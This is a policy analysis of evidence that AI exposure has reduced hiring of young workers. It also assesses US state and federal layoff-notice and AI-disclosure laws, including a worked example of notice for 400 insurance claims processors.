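The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and finds no widespread job loss. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

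Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

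The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Separations, which include both, have fallen since 2022, and for young workers the drop was at least as large in jobs highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed jobs.

The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* finds a similar pattern in government records, comparing industries within states instead of occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

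*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France blog post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily was not clearly different from employment at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

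The most pessimistic figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report, too, attributes the gap to people who were never hired.

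A fall of 700,000 seems to conflict with the growth in the most exposed occupations in ADP's data. The two studies start at different dates and define the affected jobs differently, but the choice of firms probably matters too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out firms that shut down, and the firms it includes grew faster than the economy as a whole. They report that the gap for young workers remains when firms can enter and leave the sample, so the choice of firms mainly affects their finding about total employment.

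Statistics Canada is the most skeptical about AI's role. Its study suggests that young Canadians may be having more trouble finding work but that AI is not necessarily to blame (reported in CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026).

### How much of the change is due to AI

None of this research firmly establishes that AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and Irwin and Brown note that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the missing white-collar jobs. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) report *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect.

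Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI exposure. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. In their larger sample, the same comparison reduced the difference from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

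Something other than AI may have hurt the market for young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The economists also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which a problem specific to graduates would not easily explain.

The timing is also ambiguous. The Census Bureau paper describes a drop in hiring immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but rising interest rates could also explain the drop. The later evidence fits AI better, because the gap in the ADP data kept widening long after rates had peaked.

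The best evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used conversations with the AI model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use, but did not fall in the same way in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference, so AI probably explains some of the decline in hiring, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

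This uncertainty would be a serious problem for any program that, like TAA, required proof of what caused a layoff. Economists with monthly records on millions of people cannot yet isolate AI's effect, and an official deciding whether AI caused layoffs at a single office would have far less data. Customs records show which products are arriving from abroad, but there is no comparable record of which tasks software has taken over inside a firm.

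### Four conditions behind the earlier estimates

The earlier measures worked, where they did, under conditions that AI may change:

| Condition | An estimate that depends on it | What AI probably does to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The employer lays off a particular worker on a date it can foresee | Lengthy notice cut the chance of being out of work for more than a week by 6 points (Malik and Rabier) | Little change for people who are laid off; no benefit for people never hired |
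| Other employers are hiring for the same occupation | Longer notice cut time out of work by 1.2 months (Cederlöf and colleagues) | Smaller if many firms cut the occupation at once |
| The new occupation keeps its value | TAA approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years (Hyman) | Smaller for many office courses; unknown for health care and manual trades |
| Job losses are concentrated in certain places | TAA approval raised earnings almost twice as much in high-unemployment counties (Hyman) | Less to gain from moving away |

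### A layoff the employer can foresee

A firm can cut many jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose an office has 100 clerks and 15 percent of them leave each year. If the firm stops replacing them, it has 85 clerks after one year, 72 after two and 61 after three. It has cut 39 percent of the jobs without having to give anyone notice. Much of the loss falls on the 45 people the firm would have hired over those three years to stay at 100 clerks, and nobody can identify them.

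Most of the measures studied here would do nothing for those 45 people. Notice, severance, wage insurance and, generally, unemployment insurance all require a previous job. WIOA training is open to some of them because it also serves low-income adults. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth distinguishes adjustment programs, which respond to the loss of something a person had, from policies for people who never got the opportunity. Much of AI's measured effect so far has fallen on the second group, and studies of displaced workers offer little guidance on helping them.

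Shrinking by attrition takes time, however. If AI allowed the same firm to halve its staff within a year, about 15 clerks would leave on their own and the firm would have to lay off another 35. A firm with lower turnover would also have to wait longer or lay people off. The current pattern could therefore turn into layoffs if AI reduces the need for staff faster than people leave. There may already be early signs of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California.

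Employers should often be able to foresee layoffs caused by AI, because a firm decides when to adopt software, whereas it may learn only at the last minute that it has lost its main customer. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. A firm that expects to need fewer people may not know whose jobs it will cut, but once it has decided, it could often give more than 60 days' notice.

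Firms that adopt AI to cut costs are also less likely to be near bankruptcy than firms that close because of imports. The Swedish evidence is therefore more relevant to AI job loss, since it excludes bankruptcies. More employers could also afford to pay wages through a long notice period or offer severance instead.

The Swedish estimate of notice's effect on total output may carry over less well. Workers with longer notice gained 1.16 months' pay, excluding severance. Subtracting 0.38 months' pay for the loss from delaying their move to new jobs leaves 0.78 months' pay to cover any fall in output during the 1.32 extra months they spent with their old employer. Notice therefore adds to total output only if workers' output falls by less than 59 percent during those extra months (0.78 / 1.32 ≈ 0.59).

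The Swedish workers produced an estimated 37 percent less. If software already does most of a clerk's work when notice begins, the drop in output could easily exceed 59 percent. In that case, the clerk would still benefit from being paid while looking for a job, but the employer would lose more than the clerk gained. Employers could limit this loss by giving notice before the software takes over.

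### Other employers hiring for the same occupation

When one plant closes, its accountants can look for accounting jobs elsewhere. Import competition can shrink an entire industry, but an accountant at a furniture maker can still go to work for a hospital. AI could reduce demand for accountants at the furniture maker and the hospital at the same time.

AI does not yet seem to have reduced demand for experienced workers' skills across employers. Customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Among its representatives, employment has fallen for young workers but held steady or grown for older ones, according to a review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. An experienced representative whose employer closes may still find other firms that want the same skills.

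But an occupation can keep the same number of workers for years and still have few openings for people who have just been laid off, if few workers leave and few are hired. In the ADP data, hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 across all age groups and levels of exposure.

If openings disappear, layoff notice will still replace income but will do less to help workers find a better job. The one-on-one job search help that raised earnings in the WIA trial would also do less, because caseworkers would have fewer openings to refer people to.

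Wage insurance depends less on openings in the old occupation because it supplements pay in any lower-paid job. It brought TAA workers back to work about three months sooner. But workers forced to change occupations may take a larger pay cut than TAA's version could cover. Someone whose salary fell from $70,000 to $45,000 would receive half the difference, or $12,500 a year, and would reach the $10,000 limit in less than ten months. The subsidy might still speed up the return to work, but it would leave most of the loss uncovered.

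### Skills that last long enough to repay the training

Hyman's yearly estimates for TAA show how long training can take to pay off. On his most favorable assumption about taxes, the full cost to society was about $41,900 per worker, and approved workers' later gains did not exceed it until year 7. If the gains had stopped after year 5, workers would still have been about $20,700 ahead, but society would have recovered only about $31,500 of its costs.

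AI could easily shorten the period of gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI systems' scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Someone who began a two-year programming course in 2023 would have graduated when firms were hiring fewer young programmers and AI could do much more of the work that beginners usually get.

The risk remains despite new demand for AI skills. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, find that demand for "AI fluency" has grown elevenfold since 2022. A short course may help people meet that demand, but a skill that employers began asking for so recently could lose value quickly as the tools change. In the WIOA data, trainees who aimed at highly exposed occupations gained much less than the others, which is some reason for caution.

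Training for work that AI does not do well has better prospects. McKinsey expects much of employment growth to come from health care, construction and management. The job site Indeed's Hiring Lab (2026) projects that the US labor force will shrink by 5.9 million people by 2032, largely because of retirements. It also projects that employment will fall most in sectors where AI can do little to replace the missing workers. People who retrain for work in these sectors should find employers eager to hire them.

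Moving into a growing job may take more training than a typical voucher pays for. About 85 percent of the growing jobs in McKinsey's analysis require a credential or certificate. A longer course costs more in fees and lost wages, so its benefits also have to last longer. The benefits may well last for a clerk who becomes a nurse, but no evaluation has yet followed people who retrained because of AI long enough to find out.

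### Losses concentrated in certain places

Factory closings often hit towns that depended on a single industry. Office work is spread more widely, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth says AI job losses may be less concentrated geographically.

If AI layoffs are scattered across many places, they could do less damage than the same number concentrated in a few towns. A bookkeeper who loses a job in a city where most people are still employed has more places to apply than a machinist in a town whose only factory has closed. Earnings losses also tend to be smaller where unemployment is low.

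But scattered losses also weaken one way TAA seems to have helped, which was by getting people out of areas with few openings. A machinist could leave a declining town for a growing one. If employers everywhere need fewer bookkeepers, a bookkeeper gains little by moving to another city, though changing industry could still help.

Remote work spreads the competition further, because displaced workers who can apply for remote jobs anywhere in the country will compete with applicants nationwide. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and argues, from Banque de France figures, that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Remote work explains little of the US pattern, however, since accounting for it narrowed the gap for young workers only from 17.9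 to 15.2 points.

Governments also have a harder time reaching workers when job losses are scattered across many firms. An employment office can send staff to a plant that is about to close and enroll hundreds of people in a day. It cannot do that for 300 people who each lost a job at a different firm, and it may not learn about them until they claim unemployment benefits.

### The case that exposed workers will adapt

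Many workers in occupations exposed to AI are better placed to change jobs than the factory workers who used TAA. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Manning and Aguirre, combines exposure with workers' capacity to cope with losing a job, including their savings and how well their skills transfer. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* presents this approach as a way to identify which groups and places are most exposed and which are more likely to adapt.

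Most workers in the most exposed quarter are in occupations that rate above the median, but 10.8 million are not. The advantages of workers in the higher-rated occupations do not guarantee that they will recover their pay. Savings let people pay their bills while they search for work, but the Swedish results on severance suggest that a longer search does not necessarily lead to a better job. The Chicago Fed's results show that a degree does not prevent large losses.

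The forecasts also differ on whose jobs are at risk. Indeed Hiring Lab expects AI's effects to fall almost entirely on high-wage white-collar sectors, where workers are more likely to have savings and degrees. McKinsey expects more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the lower two fifths of the pay scale, especially in office support, retail and transportation. McKinsey's forecast includes other kinds of automation and wider economic trends, which may explain much of the difference. If McKinsey's forecast is more accurate, the people who most need help will resemble the WIOA trainees more than the well-paid professionals in the optimistic account.

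McKinsey estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that about 60 percent of the job growth could be in the top two fifths of the pay scale. The Burning Glass Institute says AI is opening new routes between jobs, though only for workers who can reach them.

McKinsey estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations, with a range from 6 to 16 million, may need new jobs, and that only one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. That leaves about 9.4 million people, or roughly 940,000 a year over ten years. WIOA pays for about 200,000 training vouchers a year, and many of those go to people who would need them even without this displacement.

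### When many people need the same new jobs

Ratings of adaptability may also be too optimistic because they describe how easily one person could change jobs when others stay put. In a hypothetical case, four office occupations use similar skills, and each normally has 100 openings a year. If one stops hiring and lays off 120 people, those workers can compete for the 300 openings in the other three, which is 0.4 displaced workers per opening. If AI affects all four, so that each lays off 120 people and openings fall by half, 480 people compete for 200 jobs. That is 2.4 per opening, six times as many, although the workers are just as skilled and adaptable. Such crowding would also make notice, job search help and popular certificates less effective, because they work partly by putting one applicant ahead of another.

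Real labor markets adjust more than this. Lower costs may increase demand for what these workers produce, new occupations may appear, and some people will retire or move into unrelated work. These adjustments reduced the harm from earlier technologies, but they take time, and there would be less of it if AI spread quickly. So far the total has not changed enough to show serious crowding among experienced workers. Young people looking for their first office job may already face crowding, and they have less experience and usually less money to fall back on.

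Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that this kind of risk calls for more than helping individual workers. In an essay that Irwin and Brown summarize, he says governments should put full employment first and use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His argument fits the evidence that displaced workers lose much less when jobs are plentiful. But many care jobs pay poorly. Unless the money also raised pay, such jobs would get people back to work sooner but leave many former office workers with a large and lasting cut in earnings.

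## Laws and bills on notice of AI layoffs

US lawmakers have so far responded to AI job losses mainly by asking employers to report them. Three states have adopted rules under which employers say whether AI contributed to a layoff. Bills elsewhere would lengthen notice, extend it to smaller layoffs or attach benefits to it. The evaluations of notice laws tested longer notice and wider coverage, but none tested whether workers do better when the employer names the cause, so the measures already adopted have the least evidence behind them.

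| Measure | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York question on layoff notices | Disclosure of cause | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Disclosure of cause | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Disclosure of cause | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports on AI and jobs | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until the end of the year to decide |
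| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Reports on AI and jobs | Introduced in both chambers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Disclosure of cause | Discussion draft |
| Illinois SB 3571 | Disclosure of cause | Introduced |
| Fair Warning Act (federal) | Length, coverage and enforcement | Introduced |
| New Jersey A 5316/S 4458 | Coverage and benefits | Introduced |

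Federal bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### New York's empty checkbox

New York has the longest record. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state labor department to collect more information from employers that file layoff notices. Since March 2025, the department has asked them whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box for yes must name the technology. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box. They gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a move.

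Many of those answers may be accurate. Most layoffs have nothing to do with AI, and New York does not require notice when employers leave jobs unfilled or when layoffs are exempt under its one-third rule.

In other cases the accurate answer is unclear. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks. New software lets each of them handle 25 percent more claims, and in the same year the number of claims falls by 20 percent. The insurer now needs 64 clerks and lays off 36. Either change alone would have led it to lay off 20. The software therefore accounts for 20 of the 36 layoffs (56 percent) if the insurer counts it first, but 16 (44 percent) if the insurer counts the drop in claims first. A manager who thinks of the layoffs as a response to falling business could leave the box empty in good faith.

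Employers also have reasons to leave the box empty when they know that AI played a part. Ticking it gains them nothing and could bring bad publicity and trouble with unions, and some New York lawmakers have proposed taxing companies that replace workers with AI. Employers may also doubt that they have to answer, because the legislature did not change the notice law when the department added the question. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, as saying that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

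Companies speak more freely about AI to investors than to the state. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites the software company Oracle, whose workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. Oracle said in its annual filing that adopting AI had led to staff cuts. Such statements can exaggerate AI's role. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59 percent admitted that they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." A company may therefore have reason to overstate AI's role to investors and understate it to the state.

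That makes it hard to compare New York's zero with national counts based on employers' announcements. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and, as Giella reports, 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. If New York had only a twentieth of the 2025 cuts, that would be about 2,700 jobs. But some announced cuts never become layoffs, and others are too small or too spread out to require notice.

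The interpretation of the zero depends almost entirely on how honestly employers answer. If 2 percent of companies should tick the box and all of them do, the chance of finding no ticks among 160 companies is only about 4 percent (0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04). With full reporting, the zero therefore suggests that AI contributed to layoffs at fewer than about one company in 50. But if only one in ten of the companies that should tick the box does so, the zero is compatible with AI having contributed to layoffs at nearly a fifth of companies.

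In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff, which is consistent with companies reporting truthfully. If the same were true of 1 percent of the companies that filed notices, there would be about a one in five chance that none ticked the AI box, even if every company reported fully. But the New York question covers any contribution from AI, not just the main reason, and workers may not know why their employer cut their jobs. Gallup also noted that AI can make a wider reorganization possible without anyone calling it an AI layoff.

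The labor department could learn more by checking a sample of notices. It could start with companies that told investors AI had reduced their workforce, and ask what happened at their New York offices. Until someone does this, we can infer little from the zero about how many jobs AI has eliminated, though it is good evidence that the checkbox has produced no usable data.

### Making disclosure a legal duty

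The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires every employer that files a federal layoff notice with the state to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to" its use of AI or another technological change. Employers can no longer treat disclosure as optional, but "related to" is even looser than New York's wording. The disclosure section sets no penalty of its own, and it requires employers to tell only the labor department, so the workers may never learn the answer.

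California's law gives workers more information. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation caused layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs, the employer's notice must include how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and where. It must also describe the type of technology and the work it will take over. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027, but the text gives no date, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed.

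Lawmakers began with a much stronger bill. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show how much they removed:

| | Early version | Version of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI layoffs | 90 days | 60 days | No change to the existing 60 days |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers | No change to the existing 50 workers |
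| First claim on other jobs at larger employers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice to the state when AI permanently ends hiring for an occupation | Yes | Yes | No, but the state must report on AI and hiring by 2028 |

The final version changes only what employers tell workers, while the early version would have changed what happened to some of them. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), by the law firm Littler, notes that coverage, the length of notice and penalties stay the same. Those penalties are for failing to give notice, and the new law adds none specifically for a notice that leaves out AI.

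The deleted requirement to report an end to hiring would have been a new kind of requirement, since ordinary notice rules cover only layoffs. The promised 2028 report may recommend one like it, but by then firms may have stopped hiring for many entry-level jobs without reporting it.

Illinois and Congress are considering similar disclosures. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3571* (2026) would make employers report how many people they laid off "substantially due to" AI taking over their work, and the state would have to include the reason in any public list of layoffs. The federal draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require employers to say whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), employers would also have to estimate the percentage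 of job losses due to AI and explain any steps they took to retrain workers.

The draft addresses the problem of the 36 clerks by protecting employers that make a reasonable estimate. The insurer could report either 44 or 56 percent without risking a lawsuit over the figure. The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain what counts as a substantial factor. These provisions should make employers more willing to answer, but the totals would still combine estimates that companies had made in different ways.

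The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026) is a bill that would add the AI question to the state's notice law. Unlike the other measures, it would also set up a two-year pilot to evaluate whether employers comply and answer accurately. The pilot would not test whether the answers help workers.

Disclosure could plausibly help workers. A bookkeeper who learns that software has taken over the work might look for a different occupation sooner than one who thinks the employer ran short of money. California's description of the automated work would be more useful for this than a ticked box. But a worker could also overreact and leave an occupation in which other firms are still hiring. This is a real risk because employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has mostly held up so far.

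### The case for collecting data

Supporters mostly defend disclosure as a way to find out how AI is affecting jobs. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the California bill, argues in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) that without reliable data, governments can act only after workers have lost their livelihoods. On that view, the benefit of disclosure would come later, from better policy, so it hardly matters that no evaluation has found a benefit to the person who receives the notice.

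Layoff notices provide limited data of this kind because they cover so few job losses. New York's AI Labor Information Act would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to publicly traded companies of any size, whether or not they had laid anyone off. Each March they would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. They would also describe how they use AI and how people oversee it.

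Under New York's AI Labor Information Act, a firm that shrank from 100 clerks to 85 by not replacing those who left would have to report the unfilled jobs if AI was part of the reason. The labor department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Employers might answer more candidly if the public sees only totals.

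The legislature passed the act on June 4, and Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it in early September. If she signs it, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, though Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) says she may negotiate a delay. A business that fails to report could owe up to $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. The state could reduce or waive the fine for a business that files within 90 days of a warning.

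The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has the same purpose. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Major companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, another sponsor, says the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining.

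Critics doubt that employers can supply reliable figures. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright. The New York act does not separate the two effects, so he expects inconsistent answers. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, warns that the totals "may lead lawmakers to draw faulty conclusions." For example, a careless reader could take the zero from New York's existing checkbox as proof that AI has eliminated no jobs in the state.

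Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 951. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that even a broader version of the bill would cost the state a modest $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. Employers' costs depend on how much they have to measure. Adding a few lines to a notice they already have to send costs little. Estimating AI's effect on every position left unfilled during a year is harder, and under the New York act companies would have had to start keeping track before knowing whether the governor would sign it.

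The objections about definition are strong reasons not to ask employers about causes, but governments can still ask for facts that employers know, such as which occupations they cut, when they adopted an AI tool and what they use it for. Economists can then compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. The federal draft would also have the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau add questions on AI use to their surveys. Frazier suggests that New York get more timely information from AI companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already shown the value of that approach by using Claude conversations.

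### Longer notice for more layoffs

The Fair Warning Act (H.R. 5761), which House Democrats introduced in late 2025, has much better support from the evaluations. It would change notice for all covered layoffs, so nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused them. Law and the Workplace, a blog by lawyers at the firm Proskauer, compares it with the current WARN Act:

| | Current law | Fair Warning Act |
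|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days | 90 days |
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | 50 or more employees, or a payroll of at least $2 million |
| Closing of a site or unit | 50 job losses | 5 job losses |
| Other layoffs at one site | 500, or 50 if they are a third of the workforce | 10 within 90 days |
| Layoffs across several sites | Not combined | 250 in total |
| Pay owed for missing notice | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days, plus 30 days in damages |

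These changes would cover many of the office layoffs that the current law misses, such as 50 job cuts at a 400-person office or 40 at each of ten offices. The bill would also count remote employees toward the site that manages them or assigns their work.

By Malik and Rabier's estimates, the state laws raised the share of displaced workers with lengthy notice by 4 percentage points, which let two or three of every 1,000 displaced workers avoid being out of work for more than a week. If the Fair Warning Act raised that share by 20 points, and notice helped each worker as much, the number would rise to roughly 12. Most displaced workers would still go through a period without work.

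Many of the newly covered workers would come from small layoffs, on which the evaluations provide little evidence. Advance notice might help them more than it helps workers in large layoffs, because fewer colleagues would be applying for the same jobs. But small employers may find it harder to plan three months ahead or to keep paying people they no longer need.

The Swedish results suggest that an extra 30 days of notice would also be worthwhile for workers who receive it. New York's earlier move to 90 days suggests that employers who give notice would comply with the longer period. The effect on total output is less certain, especially if software has already taken over most of the job.

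Better enforcement may matter as much as any of these changes, because employers have often failed to give notice when the current law seemed to require it. The bill would raise what they could owe to as much as 120 days' pay and stop them from using agreements signed in advance to keep workers out of court. The Proskauer lawyers expect employers to challenge the restriction on these agreements because it appears to conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act.

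The bill would also write into law an existing regulation under which employers give governments a list of the occupations affected by a layoff, and it would create a public database of notices. Researchers could then see whether layoffs were rising faster in occupations whose work AI can largely do, whatever reason employers gave.

Illinois already requires two years' notice of a mass layoff from owners of coal mines and investor-owned power plants, an industry where decline is expected. The requirement depends on the type of business, which is easy to establish, not on the reason for the layoff. Two years would be unrealistic for most office software projects, but lawmakers could use the same approach to set longer notice for a particular industry.

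### Benefits that depend on AI as the cause

New Jersey's proposed Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. It would also require 90 days' notice when an employer lays off 25 or more people because of AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. New Jersey has required 90 days' notice of mass layoffs since 2023, so the bill would mainly add the benefits and a lower threshold for notice.

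The extra benefits would replace income for people who need longer to find work. The Swedish severance results and the 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) give little reason to expect money alone to lead to better jobs, so lawmakers should judge the proposal mainly by how well it protects income.

A bigger problem is that eligibility depends on the cause of the layoff. Two bookkeepers with the same skills could be applying for the same openings, one laid off because the employer installed new software and the other because the employer lost a client. Only the first would get the extra 26 weeks. The state would have to decide which workers qualified, much as federal investigators did under TAA, but with less evidence.

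Employers would also have more reason to deny that AI was responsible. The bill sets penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee, while 90 days' pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year is about $15,000. If the penalty were the only sanction, an employer with no work left for that person would save money by ignoring the rule. The employer could also avoid both the pay and the penalty by giving another reason for the layoff. The worker would then lose the extra benefits, and the state would lose the data that disclosure laws are meant to provide.

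A Minnesota bill would entitle people affected by AI layoffs to 90 more days of employment at their old wages, with access to retraining. New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would offer 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining program. It would also require employers to name the AI system's supplier. Employers that deliberately broke the rules could owe up to $10,000 a day.

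The Minnesota version is closer to what worked in Sweden, because people would still have a job while they looked for the next one. Under the New York bill, an employer could pay the same wages but send people home at once, which is more like severance. The Swedish results suggest that this would do less to help them find new work. In either state, 90 days is enough for a short course but not for the longer training that many growing occupations require.

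Lawmakers could avoid disputes over whether AI caused a layoff by offering the same help to everyone who is laid off, but this would cost more. By Challenger's count, AI accounts for 21 percent of the job cuts employers have announced in 2026. If that is roughly right, a program for all of those workers would cover almost five times as many people as one limited to those displaced by AI.

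## A transition plan for one AI layoff, with numbers

Suppose an insurer installs an AI system that reads claims, checks them against policies and pays the simple ones. The insurer then decides to cut 400 claims processors from an office of 1,500 people. Each earns $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. The totals below apply estimates from other workers, places and years to these 400 people. A planner can use them to see which choices matter most and which assumptions the results depend on, but they are not forecasts.

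The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that long-serving displaced workers typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their annual earnings for the rest of their careers, or about $220,000 in total. People who find similar work lose less, and those who have to change industry or occupation lose much more. On a $60,000 salary, 15 to 25 percent is $9,000 to $15,000 a year. If all 400 processors were long-serving, they would together lose $3.6 million to $6 million a year.

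### How much notice to give

Federal law may not require any notice here, so the planner may have to negotiate for it. If the 400 processors are the whole claims department, the insurer is closing an operating unit and owes them 60 days' notice. If it keeps part of the department open, the cut is treated as a mass layoff, and the one-third rule exempts it because 400 people are 27 percent of the office.

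Suppose the insurer agrees to 60 days' notice and the planner asks for one more month. In Sweden, each extra month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months. At that rate, the extra month would cut total time out of work for 400 people by 240 months.

If everyone stayed for the whole extra month and produced 37 percent less than usual, as Cederlöf and colleagues estimate, the insurer would lose 148 worker-months of output. But the Swedish workers used only about half of their extra notice before leaving. At that rate, the 400 processors would stay for another 203 worker-months, and the lost output would be about 75 worker-months. Delaying their move to new jobs would lose another 59, at 0.29 for each month of delay.

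| Illustration: one more month of notice for 400 people, in worker-months | Swedish rate | Half the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of work avoided | +240 | +120 |
| Lost output on notice | −75 | −75 |
| Delayed moves to new jobs | −59 | −29 |
| Balance | +106 | +16 |

The right-hand column covers the case where rival insurers are cutting the same job. Nobody has measured how much this would weaken the effect of notice, so halving it is a guess. The column also halves the cost of delay, because workers lose less by staying when there are few jobs to move to. The processors would still spend 120 fewer months without pay, but the gain in total output would nearly disappear.

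Even the balance of 106 is probably too favorable. The figure of 0.6 measures only the effect of notice, but the Swedish workers with longer notice also received more severance, which lengthened their time out of work. Cederlöf and colleagues include that effect in their own accounts and find a net gain of 0.29 months' pay for 2.6 months of extra notice. For one month of extra notice and 400 people, that is a gain of 45 worker-months, with a margin of error from a loss of about 60 to a gain of about 150.

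Timing could matter more than any of these adjustments. If the software already handles the claims when the extra month begins, the processors may have almost nothing to do. Lost output would then rise from 75 to 203 worker-months, and the balance at the Swedish rate would become a loss of 22. The insurer could avoid much of this by giving notice while it is still testing the software.

The US estimates are for a different change, from little or no notice to more than a month. If the reduction of 4 to 7 percentage points that Malik and Rabier report applied here, 16 to 28 more of the 400 processors would avoid a jobless spell. At half the effect, 8 to 14 more would. About 320 would otherwise be out of work for more than a week, so most would still have a jobless spell.

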